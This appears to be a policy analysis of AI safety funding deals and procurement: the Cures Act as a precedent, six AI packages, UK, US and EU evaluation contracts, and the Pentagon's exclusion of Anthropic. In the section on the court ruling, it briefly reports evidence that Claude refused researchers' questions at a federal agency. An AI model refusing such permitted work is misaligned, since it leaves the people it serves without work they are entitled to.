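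Evans later noted that the highway projects of 1987 and 1991 helped to build coalitions across party lines, but that by 1998 the majority party was getting more of them. A group that uses local projects to win support for a safety programme may therefore gain fewer votes from the other party than it once would have.

CAISI offers legislators no local benefits, but it shares a budget with many projects that do. NIST's FY2026 appropriation included far more money for earmarks than for CAISI. A legislator with a new university laboratory in the bill had a reason to vote for it even without a view on AI testing. If earmarks keep growing to secure those votes, they could leave less money for NIST's own work, including CAISI.

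### Research money and drug approval

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 combined temporary funding for medical research with lasting changes to how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and devices. Many Republicans did not want to raise taxes for research and argued that less regulation would achieve the same result. Fred Upton, a senior House Republican, saw that each side could get something it wanted and began drafting the bill with the Democrat Diana DeGette in December 2013, according to HuffPost.

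Kaplan (2016) reported in *Who wins and loses with the 21st Century Cures Act?* that more than 1,300 lobbyists worked on the bill, most of them for drug companies. Patient groups and the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm also supported it. The final version passed the House 392 to 26 and the Senate 94 to 5.

The House's 2015 version offered NIH $8.75 billion in research money over five years, with no need for annual approval. The final Act offered $4.8 billion over ten years, and Congress had to approve it every year, according to *21st Century Cures Act Sails Through Senate, President Will Sign Soon* (Ambrose, 2016). That reduced the average from $1.75 billion a year to $480 million. Democrats also defeated a plan to give some drugs longer protection from competition, but drug companies won other changes. For example, the FDA could accept summaries of data for some new uses of approved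 drugs, and companies could promote unapproved uses to insurers.

Scientific American pointed out at the time that the changes to drug approval would be permanent whether or not the research money arrived. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the Senate that the money was a "fig leaf" for gifts to drug companies and that most of it would not exist unless future Congresses provided it (Congressional Record, 2016).

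Later Congresses appropriated all $4.796 billion that the Act had authorised, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). The annual amount rose from $352 million in FY2017 to a peak of $1,085 million in FY2023, then fell to $226 million in FY2026, the final year.

An unusual rule probably helped by exempting Cures Act money, up to the authorised amount, from the legal limits on government spending. Appropriators could therefore provide it without cutting anything else. The National Science Foundation had no such exemption for the money that the CHIPS and Science Act authorised, and Congress gave it much less. But NIH later lost money because of the Cures Act's funding schedule. For FY2025, Congress kept most of NIH's funding at the previous year's level, which would have left the Cures money at $407 million, but it made an exception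 and cut that money to the scheduled $127 million.

Some legislators had feared that Cures Act money would replace increases that NIH would have received anyway. NIH's total funding rose by 3 to 9 percent every year from FY2016 to FY2023, so Congress did not use the Act to hold the total flat, but nobody knows how much NIH would have received without it.

The effects of the money running out are easier to see. The BRAIN Initiative, a brain research programme, had a budget of $680 million in 2023, $450 million of it from the Cures Act. Its budget fell by about 40 percent the next year. In spring 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million to make up for the end of the Cures money, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. The FY2027 bill contains no direct funding from the Act, according to a summary by House Appropriations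 Committee Democrats. The research lobby now has to win the money again, while the drug companies keep their approval changes.

Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that the average number of trials supporting each approval fell from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024, when 69 percent of new drugs were approved on a single trial. They say their study cannot show whether the Act or other policies caused the change.

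The decline also began well before the Act, which may have reinforced it. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* finds that the share of approvals backed by at least two main trials fell from 81 percent in 1995–97 to 53 percent in 2015–17. Trials lasting at least six months became more common over the same period, so the evidence did not weaken in every respect.

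Warren was therefore wrong about whether the money would arrive, but correctly predicted that one half of the bargain would outlast the other.

### Six AI packages

Six recent packages involving AI offer different mixtures of money, oversight and relief from regulation. Only one would put a specific new sum of public money into safety work.

| Package | What each side gives | What is binding | New public money for safety |
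|---|---|---|---|
| US spending law, January 2026 | Republicans give up most of the cuts that President Trump requested; Democrats accept smaller cuts at some agencies | The law, but CAISI has only a maximum | None: same $10m limit |
| OpenAI's proposal, March 2025 | Companies share models with federal testers; the government offers relief from some state rules | Nothing | No sum proposed |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Developers accept audits; states give up rules on building models for three years; the federal government funds CAISI | Nothing unless it becomes law | $300m over three years |
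| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Developers accept testing and outside evaluation; states lose some safety rules; federal agencies accept limits on blocking models | Nothing unless it becomes law | None in the reported terms |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies promise controls and audits; the President endorses self-policing | Nothing legally | None |
| UK agreements with four developers, 2025 | Companies offer research cooperation and possible investment; the government helps them explore public-sector uses | Nothing legally | None |

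The spending law is the only one of the six that has put money into CAISI. Congress combined the bill covering NIST with the energy and interior bills. The Commerce Department alone received about $11 billion, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. The most CAISI could receive was less than a thousandth of that. Senator Patty Murray told Democrats that the package rejected Trump's "draconian" cuts, while Tom Cole, the Republican chairman of the House committee, said it supported Trump's plan to control spending.

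Few legislators can have based their vote on CAISI, because the package contained so much else. The package got CAISI's money through Congress but probably didn't increase it. If the three bills had failed, Congress would probably have passed another stopgap, which would have kept the centre's funding near the same limit, as happened in FY2025.

### Testing in exchange for relief from state rules

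OpenAI made its proposal in a submission for the White House's AI Action Plan. Companies that chose to work with the federal government on testing would get intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from state rules on the security of advanced models. OpenAI suggested that a redesigned US AI Safety Institute could be the companies' single point of contact.

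In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI and made it the industry's main point of contact for testing. That part of OpenAI's proposal counts as "request matched" but not "change attributable", because the institute already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and officials could easily have chosen the same role for it on their own. CAISI's funding limit did not change.

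Republicans in Congress and the White House pursued relief from state rules separately. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from a large tax and spending bill. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had offered to cooperate on safety in exchange for relief, but these politicians were willing to grant it without getting anything in return. Neither the ten-year block nor the order required companies to accept testing.

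The Great American AI Act came closer to a real exchange. Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published its 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. It would place a three-year freeze on state laws on how companies build AI models, require the largest developers to hire independent auditors every six months, and give CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

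The draft's $300 million works out to $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's current maximum, although some of it would have to pay for new duties such as certifying auditors. Three weeks later, the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's separate CAISI bill with only $20 million a year. The larger figure may have been easier to propose as part of a broader deal. But the draft never came to a vote, so its sponsors did not have to find support for the $300 million.

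The sponsors then split most of the draft into 11 bills, because a single bill might have had to go through eight House committees. None of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The main safety rules went into another bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte said the pieces could be recombined for a vote in December.

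### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October 2026, after the company privately showed it to a few congressional offices. The bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, report serious incidents and let outside evaluators review them. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

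In return, developers would no longer face some state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Some of the federal duties would replace similar state duties, so not all of them would be new burdens.

*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a bill that would have the Commerce Department register evaluators and receive urgent warnings from them within 72 hours. The paper mentions no funding for this work. Developers could pay the evaluators, so the bill could increase spending on safety evaluation while giving CAISI no more money and possibly more work.

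Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law, as AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* noted. The main dispute became whether the draft was strong enough to meet that condition. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. He thought the draft's weaker emergency powers might make sense if a president could misuse stronger ones against a disfavoured company. He also preferred the draft's rules on giving auditors access to information.

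The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic was giving away important state laws in exchange for transparency rules with little enforcement. In a reply quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that any trade should produce a national policy stronger and broader than state laws could achieve, and promised to revise the wording on state powers. A company that supports safety rules in general can still gain from the particular version it drafts, so an assessor should compare the draft with the state laws it would replace.

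### Promises without legal force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. It calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

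Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight. It contains no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should use, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic, OpenAI and some of the other companies had already committed to independent evaluation, according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. For them, the accord mainly repeated that commitment.

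The government did not formally promise anything in return, but the companies may have hoped to avoid new rules, and Eastland described the accord as an attempt to do so. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the text leaves open whether the steps could later become law. The accord's most useful effect may be political. The administration had been suspicious of outside evaluators, and Trump's endorsement makes it harder for officials to dismiss a later request to fund or require their work.

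The British agreements are also voluntary, and they do not award contracts. The government signed them with Anthropic in February 2025, Cohere in June, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December, after ministers had met several of the companies. Each combines possible uses of AI in public services or science with cooperation on security research. OpenAI's also covers possible investment in data centres, and Google DeepMind's offers British scientists early access to some of the company's research tools.

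For UK AISI, the main benefits are technical information and joint research, which may be worth more than a small budget increase if they help the institute's staff test unreleased models. But the government added no public money for that work. In October 2025, after signing three of the four agreements, it published the plans that reduced the institute's annual funding.

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would give $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the institute leads. The gift came seven months after OpenAI's agreement with the government. But a company did not need such an agreement to contribute, since Anthropic had backed the fund from the start and other donors had no agreement.

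### Whether safety does better in a package

Supporters of bundling can point out that Congress has rarely passed AI safety measures on their own. CAISI's money has always come through large spending laws. In 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill to make the centre permanent, but it never became law. In September 2026 the Democrat Sam Liccardo said he had yet to see a serious AI bill reach the House floor. Cimino said that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law unless it limits state or federal regulation. If enough of them vote against laws without such limits, safety groups that refuse to trade may get nothing.

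But attaching a measure to a large bill does not guarantee that the measure will pass. The block on state AI laws failed in both the tax bill and the defence bill. Opponents can remove an unpopular measure and pass the rest of the bill, and the 99–1 vote shows how easily they can do this when few legislators will defend the measure.

The same can happen to safety funding. Critics of bundling argue that it is the easiest part of a package to drop, because the people it would protect are scattered and companies can often accept the rest of the deal without it. The Cures Act supports part of their argument. Its annual research funding fell by almost three-quarters before the final vote, while the drug industry kept many of the changes it wanted. But Congress then provided all the money it had authorised, so funding that survives the negotiations won't necessarily be neglected later.

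A package's terms can reduce the risk. The Great American AI Act would freeze state laws and fund CAISI for three years each, which avoids the Cures Act's mismatch between temporary money and permanent concessions. But the freeze would start when the bill became law, while Congress would probably still have to appropriate the money each year. A safer bargain would lift the freeze in any year Congress didn't provide the money.

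Timing also affects the terms of a deal. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was offering to override state laws during the last weeks of a Republican Congress. From January, Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and most of them have resisted attempts to weaken state safeguards. Supporters of a federal override may therefore offer more to get a deal in December, but safety groups that wait might get better terms from the new Congress, unless Trump vetoes the result.

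## How governments choose who tests and secures AI systems

A law or a package deal can fund AI testing without specifying who will do it. Officials usually choose later, through contract decisions that few legislators follow. UK AISI, NIST, the Pentagon and the European Commission's AI Office all buy some of this work from outside suppliers. Their records usually show who won a contract, but often not how many others competed for it.

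### Who gets paid

The table lists contracts for AI evaluation and security. It also includes two large American defence contracts for using AI, which matter for the Scale AI case below. A call-off is a purchase from a list of prequalified firms, and a dash marks a missing detail.

| Supplier | Work | Date | Sum | Procedure | Bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK: UK AISI and its department** | | | | | |
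| Faculty | AI safety research | Sep 2023 | £487,325 | Direct award | 1 |
| Faculty | Research on jailbreaks, phishing and other risks | Jan 2024 | £1,054,475 | Direct award | – |
| FutureHouse | Biology evaluations | Jan 2024 | £235,084 | Direct award | 1 |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluations and advice | Feb 2024 | £195,434, later £293,151 | Direct award | 1 |
| Faculty | Study of attacks on safeguards | Oct 2024 | About £299,000 | Call-off | – |
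| Arcanum | Security testing | Nov 2024 | £150,000 | Call-off | 14 |
| Mila | International AI Safety Report | Apr 2025 | £720,000 | Direct award | – |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Cyber and autonomy evaluations | Jul 2025 | £5,000,000 | Call-off | 18 |
| SaferAI | Review of UK AISI's risk methods | Oct 2025 | £63,543 | Direct award | 1 |
| RAND Europe | Risks to critical infrastructure | Dec 2025 | £348,959 | Call-off | – |
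| National Physical Laboratory | Centre for AI Measurement | Jan 2026 | £10,500,000 | Direct award | – |
| **United States** | | | | | |
| SecureBio and four others | Chemical and biological evaluations | Aug 2025 | Up to $3m | Ordering agreements | – |
| Scale AI | AI tools for Army research | Aug 2025 | Up to $99.5m | Commercial solutions opening | – |
| Scale AI | Data analysis for the Pentagon | May 2026 | $500m | – | – |
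| **EU AI Office** | | | | | |
| FAR.AI and partners | Chemical, biological and nuclear risks | Feb 2026 | – | Open tender | – |
| Technopolis and partners | Sociotechnical risks | – | – | Open tender | – |

Seven of the eleven British contracts were direct awards, including all four from the institute's first months. Excluding the National Physical Laboratory, the direct awards total about £2.9 million, half the value of the four call-offs. So competition has become more common for larger contracts, although the list is incomplete.

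The early notices barely explain why only one supplier would do. DSIT's *AI Safety Research Services* describes the first Faculty contract as a link to "a unique capability Faculty have" but does not identify that capability. The notices for Pattern Labs (DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024)) and FutureHouse (DSIT, 2024) use the same sentence about "technical reasons", changing only the company's name. All three notices give price as the only award criterion, which means little when there is only one bid.

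The institute attracted many bidders when it invited competition. Eighteen organisations, 13 of them small or medium-sized, bid for the contract that Rethink Priorities UK won, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). Find a Tender, one of the government's two contract databases, lists 14 bids for Arcanum's work. These figures make it harder to accept "technical reasons" now without further explanation, but they don't prove that DSIT was wrong about Pattern Labs, because some bidders may have been unqualified and the market had grown since early 2024.

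The largest British contract went to a laboratory that DSIT owns, which therefore had little need to lobby for it. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) again cites technical reasons and the lack of reasonable alternatives. The department signed the contract two weeks after announcing its intention to do so, as Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* shows.

Officials gave Mila, a Canadian research institute, a contract partly because of its connection to its founder, Yoshua Bengio. A British minister had appointed Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report. DSIT's notice *International Resource* (2025) says that the report's writers had to be accountable to the chair, and that only a contract with Bengio's own organisation could ensure this. It also cites Mila's expertise. By that account, the appointment largely decided the contract, but Bengio is one of the most cited researchers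 in the field, and nothing in the notice suggests that Mila lobbied for the appointment or the contract.

### Gaps in the records

An award notice may not give the final price. DSIT raised the Pattern Labs contract to £293,151 in April 2024, according to Contracts Finder (2024), the other British database. That was an increase of exactly 50 percent, the most the rules then generally allowed when a buyer needed extra services from an existing supplier. The original notice on Find a Tender does not include the increase, which is a third of the final price.

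Some notices are also late or hard to find. In October 2024 DSIT gave Smarter Society a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations. Contracts Finder (2025) dates the notice to October 2025, six months after the contract ended. When a contractor administers a fund, the evaluators it pays may not appear in the contract databases. Someone searching for AI safety contracts by title would also miss the FutureHouse notice, titled "235084" after its price in pounds, and the SaferAI notice from DSIT (2025), titled "Justification".

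American procurement records often give a spending ceiling, which can be far above what the agency spends. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) names five suppliers and a ceiling of $3 million, but not the number of bidders. The suppliers hold ordering agreements, which set terms for future orders without promising any. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* lists $331,800 committed to SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, which is about a ninth of the ceiling.

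The European Commission opened its €9 million tender in May 2025, as MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names the partners and subcontractors on the first lot and adds that FAR.AI will be a subcontractor on the fourth. Neither that announcement nor the one by SecureBio (2026), a partner, gives the contract's value or the number of rival bids.

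### Why this market invites influence

Connections helped suppliers in pandemic and defence purchasing under conditions such as urgency and vague requirements. AI testing often meets the same conditions, though it also has some features of its own.

Suppliers help governments define the work they buy. MeriTalk reported that NIST publicly asked which companies could host and run open-weight AI models (models whose files anyone can download) for CAISI's tests. Any company could answer, whereas a private conversation about the same requirement would give one supplier a head start.

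The European contracts go further. According to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors will help the AI Office set risk thresholds, build private tests and write a standard procedure for assessing models. They will influence what counts as dangerous, and will know the methods better than any rival when the next tender opens. The Office has limited staff to check their work, with a little over 40 people in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*. Technopolis, a consultancy, had worked for the Office before it won the contract on sociotechnical risks, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*. That experience may have made it the best bidder as well as the most familiar one.

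Some safety advocates want the contracts partly for the influence. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post by someone who runs a procurement company, offered AI safety groups free help with bidding and urged them to win such work and "gain the network and influence to shape AI in Europe". Trade bodies make much the same case to their members.

Suppliers keep test details secret because developers could train their models to pass leaked questions, and because a detailed test for help with biological weapons could itself be dangerous. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how good a supplier's tests are, so officials may rely more on the supplier's reputation and on people they already know.

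Many evaluators also work for the companies whose models they test. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and SecureBio's virology test has appeared in developers' safety reports. A tester that depends on a developer for future contracts has a reason to soften its criticism. But until recently, almost the only way to gain experience with unreleased models was to work with the companies that built them, so a government that excluded these testers would lose much of the available expertise.

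The test results may soon affect sales too. CAISI has agreed to support evaluation for USAi, a platform that helps federal agencies adopt AI, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*. If agencies start choosing models based on these results, developers will care much more about who designs the tests.

### Faculty and the British government

Faculty, a London AI consultancy, had close ties to Boris Johnson's government. It had worked for Vote Leave, the Brexit campaign that Dominic Cummings directed. Cummings became Johnson's chief adviser in 2019 and brought in Ben Warner, a former Faculty employee whose brother Marc ran the company. Marc Warner also sat on the AI Council, an expert committee that advised ministers.

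Between September 2023 and October 2024, the taskforce and the institute that replaced it gave Faculty three contracts worth about £1.84 million, 84 percent of it by direct award. The second contract, recorded by DSIT (2024), lasted only three months and covered subjects as different as hiding biological data and testing whether AI could write targeted phishing messages.

In 2020, when its earlier government work drew criticism, Faculty told the Guardian that it won contracts through the proper processes. The timing also makes the political explanation less likely, because Cummings and Ben Warner had both left Downing Street by mid-2021, more than two years before the first of these contracts. By the time of that contract, Johnson had also left office and Rishi Sunak was prime minister. Marc Warner's seat on the AI Council gave him access to officials on AI policy, but no public record shows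 that he used it to ask for this work.

The third contract is a partial test of whether Faculty could win without a direct award. DSIT's order form, *AISI Safeguard Survey Partner* (2024), places the contract under a purchasing system that other firms could join. Contracts Finder (2024) gives a closing date for the call-off, which suggests that DSIT invited rival offers. But the database uses the same label for small competitions and direct purchases from the system, so the label doesn't show whether Faculty had to compete. Faculty also had a year's experience with the institute by then.

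The political connection does not reach the "contact shown" level for any of the three awards, although officials must have spoken to Faculty about the work itself, as buyers do with any supplier. Faculty's commercial interests are a better-founded concern. The Guardian reported in 2025 that much of Faculty's business was reselling other companies' models, notably OpenAI's, and advising on their use. The institute was therefore paying for AI safety research from a company that also made money selling AI models.

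### Scale AI and the White House science adviser

Scale AI is an American company that prepares data for training and testing AI models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was its managing director from March 2021 to January 2025. ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios*, which reproduces his financial disclosure, lists $751,000 in salary and bonus from Scale and vested stock options worth between $1 million and $5 million. Kratsios made that disclosure as a nominee, so it does not show what he holds now.

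In February 2025, before the Senate had confirmed Kratsios, Scale announced that the US AI Safety Institute had approved it as the first outside company to evaluate models on the institute's behalf. Four months later Meta bought 49 percent of Scale for around $15 billion, as Axios (2025) reported. A company that develops AI models now owned almost half of an approved evaluator, which seems a more direct threat to the evaluator's independence than having Kratsios, a former Scale manager, in the White House.

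The large sums came from defence. In August 2025 the Army Research Laboratory gave Scale a contract worth $99.5 million, according to HigherGov (2025). The laboratory used a commercial solutions opening, in which companies propose products for a broad need and officials judge them on merit. This process is competitive, but the proposals can differ so much that officials have no common specification to compare them against.

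In May 2026 the Pentagon awarded Scale $500 million, five times the value of a September 2025 agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). The September agreement and the Army contract have similar values and dates, so a total that includes both may count the same award twice. Revolving Door Project counted only $12.3 million in Pentagon contracts for Scale during Trump's second term. Such totals depend heavily on when they were calculated and whether they include contract ceilings.

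Dan Tadross, who leads Scale's public sector business, told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the earlier contract. That explains the increase as a response to demand, but it does not address Kratsios. Scale had also worked with the Pentagon before, including on AI testing that the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes as a model for further efforts.

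In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), Kratsios told senators that he would follow conflict-of-interest guidelines and promote transparency in federal research. His office does not award Army or Pentagon contracts. Scale AI sent the office *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise*, a response to a public request for ideas about AI in science. That contact concerned science policy, so it does not meet the "contact shown" grade for the defence awards. To support a stronger finding, an assessor would need a message from the office to the Pentagon's buyers, or a ranking of bids that officials changed.

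### RAND, NIST and philanthropic money

Safety advocates have faced similar suspicions. In December 2023 the leaders of the House Science Committee complained to NIST that it planned to fund outside research for the new US AI Safety Institute but had not announced a competition or explained how it would choose recipients. They also criticised AI safety research as self-referential and too rarely tested by outside experts. Politico reported that the planned partner was the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation.

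RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had held senior posts in the Biden White House until mid-2022, and before that was founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Open Philanthropy also funded. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that Matheny, while at the White House, used a federal staff-exchange programme to hire Benjamin Buchanan from CSET and asked him to help shape AI policy. The programme is meant to bring in outside expertise, but it also gave one network of researchers several points of access to government.

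NIST replied that it had made no award and was considering a competitive process. It had little money to give, since Congress did not fund the institute until the following March. No known award to RAND followed. The complaint may have had more effect than RAND's connections. One of its signatories, Zoe Lofgren, later supported a larger budget for CAISI. When NIST bought chemical and biological evaluations in 2025, it used a public solicitation and chose five suppliers, although it may have planned to do that even without the complaint.

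RAND's European arm later won a contract from UK AISI to study risks to critical infrastructure (Stotles, *CNI Monitoring*). DSIT (2026) records the contract as a call-off. The American dispute is no reason to assume that the award was improper.

Philanthropic money had a more visible effect at the National Science Foundation (NSF). In 2023 NSF began a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with a planned $20 million for research on making AI systems safer. Open Philanthropy and its main funder, the foundation Good Ventures, helped fund it. NSF announced $10.9 million of grants that October.

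The donors could influence the programme without choosing the winners, because its scope already favoured some kinds of research. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better ordinary performance, such as greater accuracy. Many AI safety researchers draw the same distinction because they worry that "safety" grants will otherwise pay for more capable models. A computer scientist who believed that greater accuracy was the best route to safety would have had to seek funding for that work elsewhere.

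This case supports "request matched", because the donors and NSF agreed on a specific purpose before any grants went out. It may well deserve the highest grade, because a programme of that size probably depended on the donors' share. But an assessor would need an earlier NSF plan to know how much the agency would have spent alone. NSF reviewers still compared proposals, which makes the arrangement more open than a direct award to a favoured think tank. The same questions apply to UK AISI's Alignment Project, where OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for safety research on systems like their own.

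### The Pentagon's four awards

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for prototypes of advanced AI for military and administrative work. These were "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most federal procurement rules. According to the department's notice for OpenAI, only about $2 million was committed at the start.

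The equal ceilings suggest that officials wanted to try several leading models and had not ranked them. All four companies could plausibly do the work. Senator Elizabeth Warren later questioned xAI's selection because its owner, Elon Musk, had led the administration's cost-cutting effort until May. Musk and Trump had quarrelled publicly in June, a month before the xAI award, so the award is less likely to have been a simple personal favour. But officials may have chosen xAI before the quarrel, and the ceilings alone cannot show why they chose it.

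### Anthropic's exclusion

The Pentagon wanted companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

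Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts reached different results. In August the California court found the government's administrative record "slim" and ruled for Anthropic. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the court called the designation unlawful retaliation. The law in that case concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a national security system, and the court permanently blocked the government from using it against Anthropic.

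Anthropic challenged the other designation in the federal appeals court in Washington (*Brief of Petitioner*, 2026). The court had already refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the danger of interfering with wartime decisions against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

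On 25 September the court ruled for the government by two votes to one. The majority read this second law more broadly, as covering the risk that anyone might interfere with a system, whether or not they meant harm. It also held that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and had no connection to the company's public advocacy on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The department had skipped a required procedure before excluding the company, but the majority considered the error harmless.

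The court did consider fitness for the work. The government submitted evidence that Claude, Anthropic's model, had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the resulting fear of failure during an operation as reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. Accepting the fear as reasonable did not amount to finding that Claude was worse than its rivals.

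OpenAI announced an agreement for classified use within hours of the February decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal also included principles against mass domestic surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. But OpenAI accepted wording that allowed all lawful purposes and tied its limits to existing law, while Anthropic wanted limits of its own. This difference in terms could explain why the Pentagon kept OpenAI as a supplier and lost Anthropic, even if OpenAI had no better standing with officials.

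The refused term probably decided Anthropic's place in Pentagon work, but it does not explain the breadth of the punishment. A department that dislikes a supplier's terms can end the contract and buy elsewhere. It has no obvious need to stop a civilian agency from using the same product, or a defence contractor from using it for unrelated work. The wider ban fits the California court's finding of retaliation much better, and Anthropic's poor standing probably explains much of it.

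Another possible motive is financial. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who helped drive the decision, had a multimillion-dollar stake in an Anthropic competitor, according to Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival* (2026). The stake is a serious reason to examine his role, but it does not show that Hegseth or Trump would have decided differently without him. Conflict-of-interest rules exist partly because such motives are hard to prove afterwards.

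Lobbying did not protect Anthropic, which declared more federal lobbying spending than OpenAI or Nvidia in the first nine months of 2026. Like the weaker firms in the Canadian defence study, though, it may have lobbied more because it was already in trouble.

The exclusion from defence contracts remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*), while the California injunction still blocks the broader measures. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it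 had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Testing by agreement

According to the House Science Committee (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI in 2025 to seek unpaid testing agreements with AI developers, which involve no bidding. CAISI and the developer negotiate what the testers may examine and publish, so a company with good access to officials could try to win easier terms without appearing in any contract database.

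A June 2026 executive order called for a wider voluntary framework, under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the administration has created one in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

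Anthropic was suing the government at the time, so the withdrawal may have been further retaliation. That is less certain because OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, also had to hold back a model. Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request, but this difference could also reflect greater risks from Anthropic's models. Choosing between these explanations would require the test results and the standard that officials applied to each company.

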